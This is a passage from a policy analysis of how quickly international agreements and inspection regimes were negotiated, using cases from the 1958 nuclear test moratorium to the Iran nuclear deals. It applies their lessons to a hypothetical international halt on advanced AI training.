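The lack of a draft accounts for some of the delay, but not most of it. A complete text in December 2021 might have saved the negotiators the 14 months it took to write one, but they would still have faced the 27 months of bargaining that followed the zero draft. The annex is even stronger evidence that the lack of a draft was not the main obstacle, because by July 2026 the negotiators had agreed principles, draft contracts and two detailed models, and they were still far apart.

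Governments also had a partial model for the annex. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO's members spent four years negotiating a framework for influenza alone, under which manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines and other benefits. The framework gave governments terms and procedures to draw on for the annex, but it did not settle how much companies should owe for other diseases.

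The number of states does not by itself explain much of the delay in this case, because the same large membership finished the amendments on time. More than 190 governments could take part, and seeking consensus among them gave small groups the power to delay, but governments often negotiated in blocs. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, explained that 47 African countries combined their expertise and spoke with one voice because each might send only one or two negotiators, while other countries sent 20 to 25.

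Consensus was also a choice, because WHO's constitution lets two thirds of the Assembly adopt a treaty. The vote that Slovakia forced showed that one objector could not stop the agreement. A majority could in principle adopt the annex over either camp's objections, but this would achieve little. The system needs viruses from countries where outbreaks begin and vaccines from countries where the manufacturers are, so either side could make the annex useless by staying out.

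Fading urgency is a more plausible explanation. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, three months after the zero draft appeared, so almost all the bargaining over a full text took place after the worst was over. Amprou called it "quite risky" to negotiate for too long, because the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start leave. Yet the negotiators on the Regulations worked through the same decline in attention. And at the height of the pandemic, governments took 22 months just to agree to negotiate. Newer alarm over WHO's funding and the American withdrawal also contributed to the final push in 2025.

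The division of costs and benefits explains more of the record than any of these. It explains why states took longest to agree on technology transfer in April 2025, why they have disagreed about pathogen sharing ever since, and why the amendments could pass without either subject. The pandemic may have made this dispute harder to settle. Governments that had waited for vaccines while others bought more than they needed came to the talks determined not to rely on goodwill again. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round demanded contracts.

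Negotiations on an AI halt could start with far fewer than 190 states, because few countries have companies or laboratories that can train the most advanced systems. But if negotiators wanted every country to join, governments without leading developers might ask for something in return, such as access to existing AI systems or a share of the income from them. The talks would then have to settle how to share these benefits as well as what development must stop.

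## Faster routes that avoid a new treaty

Governments that cannot wait years for a new treaty have sometimes declared parallel restraint, voted for a binding UN Security Council resolution, or brought a state into an existing treaty.

| Route | Case | Count starts | Commitment takes effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations | Nuclear testing moratorium | American offer, 22 August 1958 | Date set for the pause, 31 October 1958 | 70 |
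| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1373 on terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Adoption, 28 September 2001 | 17 |
| Joining an existing treaty | Syria's chemical weapons | Sarin attack, 21 August 2013 | Binding decisions on disarmament, 27 September 2013 | 37 |

All three took less time than the notification convention, which entered into force 184 days after the Chernobyl accident. The count for the moratorium understates the delay, though, because it starts from an offer rather than from 1954, when fallout began to alarm the public.

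### The testing moratorium of 1958

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, while the United States and Britain continued theirs. That summer Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva agreed that policing a test ban was technically possible. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower proposed in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that talks on a ban open by 31 October. He offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The United States might then renew the pause each year if an inspection system was working and governments were making progress on wider arms control.

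Khrushchev objected that a one-year pause was meaningless because it took a year to prepare the next series of tests. He accepted the date for the talks, but the Soviet Government proposed limiting them to two or three weeks. The talks lasted until January 1962.

Testing sped up as the date approached. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Americans added explosions to their programme, an effort nicknamed "Operation Deadline", and held the last one shortly before midnight on 30 October. The Soviet Union, which considered itself released from its earlier promise, set off 14 explosions between 30 September and 25 October. If governments announced an AI halt weeks in advance, developers would have a similar reason to hurry their largest training runs.

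The three governments never agreed on a text for the moratorium. Each made its own statement on its own terms, and no inspectors checked compliance. The Soviet Union continued testing for a few days after the talks opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said on 7 November that these tests freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off on testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped.

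Without an agreed text, the governments also had no shared definition of what they had given up. In 1960 the United States wanted to set off nuclear explosions underground to learn how to detect them. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that unless Soviet scientists could inspect the devices, Moscow would regard the explosions as weapon tests and the moratorium as broken. The Americans offered to pool old weapons for all three powers to examine, but the Soviet Union would not contribute any, and the Americans postponed the experiments. Governments that declared an AI halt in separate statements could have the same argument over a large training run that one of them described as safety research.

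### Why neither side tested for almost three years

The formal promises soon became weaker. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American pause by only two months, to the end of the year, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time magazine. The Soviet government promised that August not to test unless the West did, as The Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959). Then, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. The United States did not test for the next twenty months, although it had promised only to give advance notice.

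Fear of blame seems to have been the main reason governments held off resuming nuclear tests. Whichever government went first would take most of the criticism for renewed fallout. In 1961 the new US president, John F. Kennedy, came under strong pressure to resume. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing if sixty days of negotiation brought no agreement, and a Gallup poll in July found that supporters of resuming outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Kennedy held back partly because 25 non-aligned governments were about to meet in Belgrade and the United States wanted their support at the UN. The Soviet leaders made a similar calculation. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) suggests that early that year they expected the United States to test first and take the blame.

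Some advisers also thought the military risk of waiting was tolerable. In August 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need for American tests. It also said that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, and that there was no evidence whether it had. For underground tests, the moratorium depended on trust. The Joint Chiefs disputed the panel's conclusions.

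### The Soviet return to testing

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first explosion two days later. In a televised address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months. The largest had a yield of 58 megatons, almost four times that of Castle Bravo.

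The Soviet government blamed the dispute over Berlin and France's nuclear tests. France had never joined the moratorium and had set off four explosions by April 1961. Tsarapkin had complained that France was in effect testing for its allies. Jacobson and Stein consider this plainly false, because the French devices were too simple to interest the Americans or the British. But they think the Soviet Union may really have worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. The CIA, writing a week after the announcement, gave more weight to military demands, especially for work on missile defence, and to Western firmness over Berlin. It estimated that Soviet leaders made the final decision in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites.

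Those preparations exposed the moratorium's main weakness, which was that the governments' statements did not prohibit preparing for tests, and the Soviet Union could prepare in secret. Experts thought a series of this size took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or more. Kennedy believed that American preparations would leak and that the world would take them as a decision to test, so the United States made very few. It carried out a small underground test on 15 September 1961 but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Kennedy said in the address that an open society could not keep its best scientists waiting for tests that might never take place.

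A declared pause in AI training would have the same weakness if it let developers keep building data centres and improving their algorithms. The developers that had prepared most could start a much larger training run as soon as the pause ended, so the country where they worked would gain the most by ending it. Detecting the run, even immediately, would not remove that advantage.

### Resolution 1373: a duty on every state in 17 days

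The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Under the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council impose measures once it has identified a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

The Council used these powers on 28 September 2001, by a vote of 15 to none (UN Security Council, 2001). Members had already settled the draft in private consultations. No state had to sign or ratify anything, so there was no delay between agreeing the text and its entry into force.

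The UN's *Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001) uses different wording for orders and requests. The Council "decides" that all states shall make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny them safe haven and control borders effectively. It only "calls upon" states to exchange information faster and to join the existing treaties on terrorism. It also set up a committee of all its members to monitor compliance and asked every government to report to it within 90 days.

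The Council could act quickly partly because governments had already adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, though it was not yet in force. The Council made similar duties binding on all states at once, with less protection for people accused of crimes. It also helped that the permanent members all wanted to suppress terrorism and did not have to give up any weapon or programme of their own.

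Costa Rica's representative at the UN said that with Resolution 1373 the Security Council had, for the first time in history, legislated for the rest of the international community (Talmon 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislature*). The Council had ordered states to do many things before, but even its more ambitious decisions of the 1990s, such as setting up war crimes tribunals, concerned a particular conflict in a particular place (Marschik 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislator*). Resolution 1373 applies to terrorism anywhere and has no end date. According to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, Talmon treats general duties of this kind, which cover an indefinite number of cases, as the mark of legislation.

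The objection is that most states never consented. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but here 15 governments made rules for about 190. Some international lawyers suspect that the United States used the emotion after the attacks to secure duties that other governments would have refused in a treaty. The unanimous vote weakens this objection only slightly, since most states had no vote. Still, Chapter VII exists for urgent threats, and waiting for every parliament to ratify the 1999 treaty would have left gaps for terrorists to use.

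*The Security Council as World Legislator* (IILJ, 2006), a report on a panel discussion at New York University, observes that states that reject the Council's authority can also ignore it if it stretches its powers too far. Even governments that accepted the resolution could decide whom its duties covered, including their domestic opponents, because the Council did not define terrorism. The resolution also sets no penalty for states that fail to comply.

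For an AI halt, the veto matters more than any of this. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and either could veto a resolution. The Council therefore could not impose a halt on either country, but once both had accepted one, the Council could extend it to every other country within weeks.

### Syria's entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 9 September John Kerry, the American secretary of state, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, took up the idea the same day.

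Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. It required Syria to list its weapons within a week and aimed to eliminate them by mid-2014. Also on 14 September, Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It promised to apply the treaty provisionally until it became binding 30 days later.

On 27 September, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, approved a timetable much faster than the treaty's usual one. Hours later, the Security Council made that timetable binding in Resolution 2118. The Council warned that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but doing so would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

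Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It missed several deadlines, but the last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, 306 days after the attack. Governments removed this arsenal from a country at war in less time than WHO's members took to decide whether to negotiate a pandemic treaty.

This speed depended on work other states had finished long before. The convention already contained the definitions and the duty to disarm, and the OPCW already had trained inspectors. Without the convention, Kerry and Lavrov would have had to write rules for declaring, inspecting and destroying the weapons while the United States considered an attack. The threat of force also gave Syria a reason to join, and Russia had enough influence to make Syria cooperate.

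The arrangement worked well for the weapons Syria declared, but not for any it hid. OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed renewing the investigation. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

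There is no treaty limiting AI training that a reluctant state could join. If a few governments agreed one in advance and set up an organisation to run it, others could join within weeks of a crisis. But the threat of force that pushed Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention would be far less credible against a major nuclear power.

### Whether interim restraint leads to a treaty

Kennedy came to believe that the moratorium had made a test ban harder to reach. In his March 1962 address, he argued that the Soviet Union would not accept an effective ban as long as an uninspected moratorium could stop Western tests while leaving the Soviets free to prepare in secret. The moratorium had given the Soviet Union a pause in American testing, the main thing it would have gained from a treaty, without requiring it to admit inspectors.

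The timing of the next offers gives this argument some support. On 3 September 1961, four days after the Soviet announcement, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests with no international controls, which the West had never offered before. Khrushchev rejected it within a week. In November, however, the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country would monitor with its own instruments, along with a moratorium on underground tests. Both sides had moved towards the design of the 1963 treaty within three months of the moratorium's collapse. But the Western offer is weak evidence of a new willingness to compromise, because Jacobson and Stein report that the officials who drafted it mainly wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union and did not expect it to accept.

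The record of the talks suggests the opposite. Negotiators agreed on seven articles of a comprehensive treaty in the first five months of the moratorium, and they came closest to a deal in the spring of 1960, while the moratorium still held and shortly before the U-2 incident. The moratorium was also useful without a treaty. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958, and the same powers carried out no known tests from late 1958 to September 1961.

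The way the moratorium ended did more damage than the pause itself. Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1962 the British delegate answered the Soviet demand for a pause in underground tests with "Once bitten, twice shy", and negotiators could not agree on the limited ban until Khrushchev dropped that demand. Burma's ambassador, whose government wanted a compromise, feared that if such a pause broke down, the treaty would collapse too.

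Shorter and narrower promises had a better record, though there are few examples. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), Kennedy suspended underground tests during the January talks on inspections but refused an indefinite moratorium. Those talks failed, and the United States was free to continue testing. That June, Kennedy made a conditional promise not to test in the atmosphere, which other governments could check from a distance. The three powers agreed on the limited treaty 45 days later. The 2013 interim deal with Iran, which included inspections, led to a fuller agreement in 2015.

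Governments kept joining the 1999 treaty on terrorist financing after Resolution 1373 was adopted. The treaty entered into force in April 2002 and now binds most states. The resolution probably helped, because it urged governments to join and had already obliged them to pass many of the laws the treaty required. It did less for a broader convention on terrorism, which governments had been negotiating since 2000. The resolution did not define terrorism, which let governments avoid the question, and two decades later they still disagreed over the convention's scope.

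Interim restraint seems more likely to lead to a treaty if it is brief, outsiders can check it, and governments expect it to lapse without a treaty. Eisenhower tried to create that expectation in 1958 by making each renewal depend on working inspections and progress in arms control. Neither condition had been met by the end of 1959, but the United States still did not test, so the Soviet Union had little reason to think that refusing inspections would have consequences. Such a deadline would be even harder to enforce in an AI halt. To keep up the pressure for a treaty, governments would have to be willing to let developers resume the training that they had stopped because it was dangerous.

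## How much time inspection adds

None of the treaties that governments concluded soon after a crisis provided for inspections inside a rival's facilities. Syria did admit inspectors within weeks in 2013, but under threat of attack and through a treaty that already existed.

Slower agreements give a better idea of how much time inspection adds. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors verify this. According to the OPCW (2020), the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was the first multilateral treaty to require states to eliminate a whole category of weapons of mass destruction by a deadline. Iran agreed with six powers to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in 2013 and to accept long-term limits in 2015,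 and the IAEA monitored both deals.

None of these agreements followed a single shock with a clear date, so the table counts from the opening of talks.

| Interval | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran, interim deal | Iran, full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open | November 1981 | March 1980 | September 2013 | November 2013 |
| Opening of talks to agreed text | 6 years | 12 years 6 months | 59 days | 597 days |
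| Agreed text to taking effect | 176 days | 4 years 8 months | 57 days | 186 days |
| Taking effect to first inspections | 30 days | About 1 month | None | None |
| Total | 6 years 7 months | About 17 years | 116 days | 783 days |

The INF total includes 475 days when the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks. The count for Iran's interim deal leaves out secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman. Including them would move its start about six months earlier. The two Iran deals were political commitments rather than treaties, so they did not have to wait for ratification.

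Inspection did not cause most of these delays. The time it did add is easier to estimate if we separate three tasks: accepting foreign inspectors in principle, writing the rules for their visits, and hiring and equipping them.

### Accepting inspection in principle

The United States had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). The 1962–63 dispute over whether to allow three or seven visits a year was part of that disagreement.

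Inspection was not the main obstacle when the INF talks opened in November 1981. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most West European capitals. In response, NATO planned to station 572 American missiles in Europe unless the talks made them unnecessary. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns et al., 2012) describes years of argument over whether to count British and French missiles, aircraft, and Soviet missiles in Asia. The American draft of February 1982 called for strict verification but did not specify how it would work. The Soviet delegation left in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and returned in March 1985.

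The Soviet Union changed its position on inspection in the autumn of 1986. In September, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed that each could send inspectors to large military exercises on another's territory, and that the host could not refuse. Eduard Shevardnadze, then the Soviet foreign minister, later called this acceptance of inspection "a historical threshold". In October, when Gorbachev met President Reagan in Reykjavik, the Soviet side also accepted on-site inspection for the INF missiles in principle. But it was still reluctant to discuss details that December, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

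The Americans set out detailed inspection measures on 12 March 1987. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, reported that few American officials expected the Soviets to accept the whole package. But the Soviet draft treaty of late April included most of it and in places went further. For example, it would have let inspectors into American bases in other countries and into private factories.

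The Americans had proposed inspecting any site where a missile might be hidden, which was easier to do while they expected Moscow to refuse. The proposal would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. After Gorbachev agreed in July to eliminate all the missiles worldwide, American officials decided that the risk to secret facilities and private property outweighed the benefit, and they dropped the proposal.

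The chemical weapons talks went through a similar reversal. In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty that allowed short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union rejected this as a licence to spy. In August 1987 Shevardnadze told the negotiators in Geneva that Moscow now wanted mandatory inspections too. By July 1991 the United States and three allies were proposing a weaker system that would let a government offer inspectors less than full access.

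### Writing the rules

Most of the bargaining over INF inspections took place in 1987. The Americans presented a draft inspection protocol on 14 September, and the negotiators finished it in 85 days. The protocol was the longest and most complex part of the treaty.

Negotiators had to settle many details of each inspection. Suppose ten Soviet inspectors land in Frankfurt to check an American missile base. The United States must already have received a list with their names. American escorts meet them, and once the team's leader names a site, the escorts have nine hours to get them there. In the first round of inspections, the team then has 24 hours to confirm how many missiles, launchers and other treaty items are present.

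The two sides disputed several of these rules. The Soviet negotiators at first assumed that inspectors would count only what the host showed them. The Americans wanted inspectors to be able to look inside any structure or container on the site that could hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher, and the Soviets eventually agreed. The Soviets also resisted short notice of inspections, arguing that hosts needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. The Americans insisted on short notice because a host with days of warning could move a hidden missile.

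One of the hardest problems came up only in October. The Soviet Union disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, looked almost the same from outside as that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One factory, in Votkinsk, had assembled both. The two sides agreed to station up to 30 American inspectors at the factory gates for up to 13 years. The inspectors could scan every missile canister that left and open eight a year. The Soviet Union demanded the same right at an American plant in Utah, although no comparable problem existed there.

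The missiles were also in countries that were not parties to the treaty. Five NATO members had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia had to agree to admit American inspectors. An AI halt that covered data centres abroad would need similar consent.

The two sides continued to negotiate the inspection rules after signing the treaty. Between March and May 1988, their officials met for three more rounds and settled more than a hundred practical points, including whether inspectors could carry a flashlight. More serious disagreements over what the treaty meant delayed the Senate's final debate until the two governments exchanged a formal clarification in May. Inspectors worked under provisional arrangements until December 1989, almost 18 months after the first visits, when the governments signed a full agreement on inspection procedures.

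Writing the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. Civilian factories make chemicals that a government could also use in weapons, so inspectors would have to visit private companies as well as military sites. As the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, the most contentious measure was the challenge inspection, which any member state can request if it suspects another of cheating. Negotiators had to let inspectors arrive quickly enough to catch a violator before it could remove the evidence, while still protecting military and commercial secrets.

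Some governments, including China's, wanted the organisation's 41-member Executive Council to approve each inspection request first. Others feared that a suspected state's allies on the Council would block inspections. Under the compromise, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host can cover sensitive equipment and restrict which rooms inspectors enter, but must then try to show in some other way that it is complying. Up to five days can pass after the host is warned before inspectors enter the site, which is a long time if the evidence is easy to move.

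Governments tested such procedures before settling the text. According to a report of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in June 1992 Spain submitted a report on a trial challenge inspection and Norway sent research on operating procedures. The resulting *Draft Convention* (1992) is more than 170 pages long, whereas the 1962 draft of a limited test ban filled four. Negotiators finished in September 1992, five years after the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections. They spent part of that time on other questions, such as how to destroy existing stockpiles.

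### Hiring and equipping the inspectors

When the INF Treaty was almost ready, neither side had an organisation to carry out the inspections. In December 1987 a ten-person American task force began planning one. Its leader, General Eugene Daniel, recalled that it had no money, "no people for a new agency, no structure". On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. The agency began its first inspections on 1 July, 168 days later.

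| Date in 1988 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Presidential order |
| 8 February | First 40 or so staff start work in a vacant office |
| Mid-March | Agency has identified 200 inspectors |
| 7 April | Practice inspections begin at American missile sites |
| 1 June | Treaty enters into force |
| 1 July | First inspections in the Soviet Union |

The agency could move this fast because it borrowed almost everything. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people, including Russian linguists, missile specialists and officers who had served in Moscow, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the other candidate to run the inspections, had 188. The Air Force supplied aircraft after planners found that leasing a fleet would cost more than $50 million a year. The Americans had the right to visit 130 Soviet sites in the first two months, and planners had expected the work to need up to 400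 people and over $120 million a year.

The agency also took risks because it was in a hurry. General Roland Lajoie, its director, had no time for a full training programme, so he personally chose experienced officers to lead the teams and relied on their judgement. Two senior colonels advised postponing the practice inspections because the agency was not ready. Lajoie insisted on starting on time, and one participant later called the exercises among the wisest things the agency did, because the teams made their mistakes before the treaty took effect.

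The OPCW had to recruit staff from many countries and could not borrow them from an army. The draft convention of August 1992 therefore included a text setting up a Preparatory Commission to build the organisation before the treaty took effect. The commission first met on 8 February 1993, 26 days after the convention opened for signature, and set up a provisional secretariat within its first year or so, according to Stock in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The secretariat prepared manuals, equipment and training while governments ratified the convention.

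Ratification took longer than these preparations required. The convention needed 65 ratifications, and Hungary provided the 65th on 31 October 1996. The convention took effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. This fixed waiting period gave the secretariat a firm date for hiring and training inspectors, and inspections began that June.

Setting up inspections therefore delayed neither treaty by much. The INF inspection agency was being set up while the Senate considered the treaty, and the first inspection came only 30 days after the treaty entered into force. If governments in a crisis brought an AI halt into force within days, they would not have the months that ratification gave the INF agency to prepare, and hiring inspectors could become the longest remaining step.

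### Why Iran's interim deal came sooner

Iran had accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear sites in a safeguards agreement that took effect in 1974. Foreign ministers opened a new round of talks in September 2013, soon after Hassan Rouhani became president. On 24 November they agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, which took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, which kept it further from weapons-grade material, and limited work at its main nuclear sites. In return it received partial relief from sanctions.

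Kimball (2014) notes in *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal* that, on the day the deal took effect, the IAEA reported that daily inspections had begun at the enrichment plants in Natanz and Fordow. The agency already knew the plants and had cameras and staff there. Even so, its head, Yukiya Amano, said in his *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* that it would need nearly twice the staff resources for verification in Iran, along with more equipment and access to additional locations.

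Even a well-established inspectorate needed longer to get access to unfamiliar places. Inspectors first visited centrifuge workshops under the deal in early February 2014. They visited two uranium sites in May, more than three months after the freeze began, according to an IAEA (2015) report.

The interim deal's modest terms also saved time. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) describes the deal as consisting of "voluntary measures" that would last six months unless both sides renewed them. Iran mostly had to stop expanding its programme and did not have to dismantle its plants. Each side could reverse its concessions if the talks failed, so neither had to settle how much enrichment Iran could keep in the long run.

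Settling those questions took another 597 days. The negotiators extended the interim deal in July 2014 and again that November, and reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. One of the last disputes was over inspections at places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, even though inspectors had been in the country for four decades. In May 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly ruled out inspections of military sites. The final text gave Iran and the other parties up to 24 days to resolve a disputed request for access.

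The full agreement took effect 186 days later, in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. Iran spent most of that time doing this work.

States that wanted a quick, inspected pause in AI training could copy the interim deal's short duration and modest demands, but they could match its speed only if they already had inspectors in data centres.

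### What urgency has shortened

| Task | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran, interim deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting inspection in principle | 4 years 10 months (November 1981 to October 1986) | 3 years 4 months (April 1984 to August 1987) | None, since Iran already had inspectors |
| Writing the rules | 9 months (March to December 1987) | 5 years 1 month (August 1987 to September 1992) | Part of two months of talks |
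| Setting up the inspectorate | 5½ months (January to July 1988) | 4 years 3 months (February 1993 to April 1997) | Under two months to expand at the main plants |

Political urgency shortened the writing of the INF rules. In September 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed that Reagan and Gorbachev would sign the treaty in Washington that December. The negotiators then worked almost around the clock for two months, and finished initialling the documents on the plane to the summit. Bohlen and colleagues write that the negotiators had little earlier work on verification to build on. That they still wrote the rules in nine months suggests that rivals can agree on inspections quickly if both leaders want a treaty, though two governments have an easier task than the dozens that negotiated the chemical weapons rules.

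Urgency also sped up the recruitment of INF inspectors, because the Pentagon could order people and aircraft to move. An international body has to hire and train its own staff, and in none of the cases here did one do that from scratch in less than six months.

There is much less evidence that urgency makes a powerful state accept inspectors. The missile crisis persuaded Khrushchev to offer two or three inspections a year but no more. In 1983, when relations between the superpowers were at their worst in decades, the Soviet Union left the INF talks. In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja, but negotiators still took more than four years to agree on challenge inspections.

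The Soviet reversal of 1986 had more to do with a change of leader. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West so that he could cut military spending and reform the economy, and he was willing to give up secrecy that earlier leaders had defended. The American missiles in Europe gave him another reason to want a treaty. Chernobyl may have contributed, since the accident showed the harm that secrecy could do five months before the Stockholm agreement. But even if the accident helped a reforming leader, it is weak evidence that another shock would sway a government determined to keep inspectors out.

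The INF Treaty offers the best available estimate for two rivals that have already accepted inspection in principle. The first inspections began 477 days, or nearly 16 months, after the first detailed American proposal for them. Negotiators spent some of that time deciding which missiles to destroy, so inspection alone added less. Recruiting inspectors while diplomats were still writing the rules could have saved time, but the Americans had to build their inspection agency after the signing, once they knew how many sites it would visit and what its inspectors could do there.

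## What makes negotiations faster or slower

The treaties described so far differ in so many ways that comparing any two cannot isolate one cause of delay. Economists and political scientists have timed much larger samples of agreements, most of them unrelated to a crisis. Their results show which features usually accompany long talks, and game theory suggests some reasons.

### Evidence from larger samples

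*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements, recording how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 negotiations and found that first proposals from intergovernmental organisations were associated with longer talks on security but shorter talks on other subjects. Governments that are already stuck may leave the first proposal to an organisation, so this doesn't prove that such organisations slow down security talks.

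Research on trade gives more precise estimates. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, in which groups of countries lowered trade barriers for one another. On average, 28 months passed between the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal.

To find out what lengthened the talks, they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. In any month, some fraction of the negotiations still under way will end in a deal. The model estimates how much a feature such as the number of countries raises or lowers that fraction. It makes no assumption about whether talks become more or less likely to succeed as they drag on. Their coefficients imply the following effects:

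| Difference between two negotiations | Effect on the monthly rate of reaching a deal |
|---|---|
| Twice as many countries | 36% lower |
| Countries from more than one region | 50% lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to the size of the economy | 50% higher |
| Twice the average income | 19% higher |

If the monthly rate at which negotiations conclude stayed constant throughout, doubling the number of countries would lengthen an average negotiation from 28 months to about 44. Moser and Rose found no clear effect on duration from covering services as well as goods, or from American or European participation.

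More demanding agreements also tend to take longer. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2016) found that trade agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) compared 198 trade negotiations and measured how far each new agreement went beyond what its members had accepted before. Democratic governments usually finished faster than others, but they became reluctant once an agreement required them to go further on about a fifth of their usual provisions. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that voters cannot easily predict the effects of unfamiliar rules.

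Averages like the 28 months describe only talks that succeeded. Konken and Lee (2020) found that, among negotiations the United States and Canada had begun, a third of those on investment treaties and half of those on trade agreements never produced a deal. The main causes were the scope of the talks and a change of government after an election. A forecast based on completed treaties therefore estimates only how long talks last if they succeed.

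Governments also tend to negotiate faster when an agreement has an end date. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) examined a random sample of agreements on many subjects and found that governments bargained twice as long when an agreement had no fixed end date as when it had one or was otherwise short-term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016), which also used a random sample, found that the typical agreement has a finite duration.

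Governments may put end dates mainly on simple agreements, in which case the end date itself saves less time than the comparison suggests. For example, negotiators needed 59 days for the six-month Iran deal and 597 for the long-term one, but the long-term deal also had to settle how much uranium Iran could enrich. Bearce and colleagues nevertheless conclude that negotiators can choose an end date if they want a fast agreement more than a durable one. Negotiators of an AI halt would also have that choice.

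### Why a lasting deal is worth holding out for

The theory behind this result comes from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which argues that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will bind them for decades. Earlier theorists had held that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepted that this helps enforce an agreement, but noted that governments must first agree on its terms.

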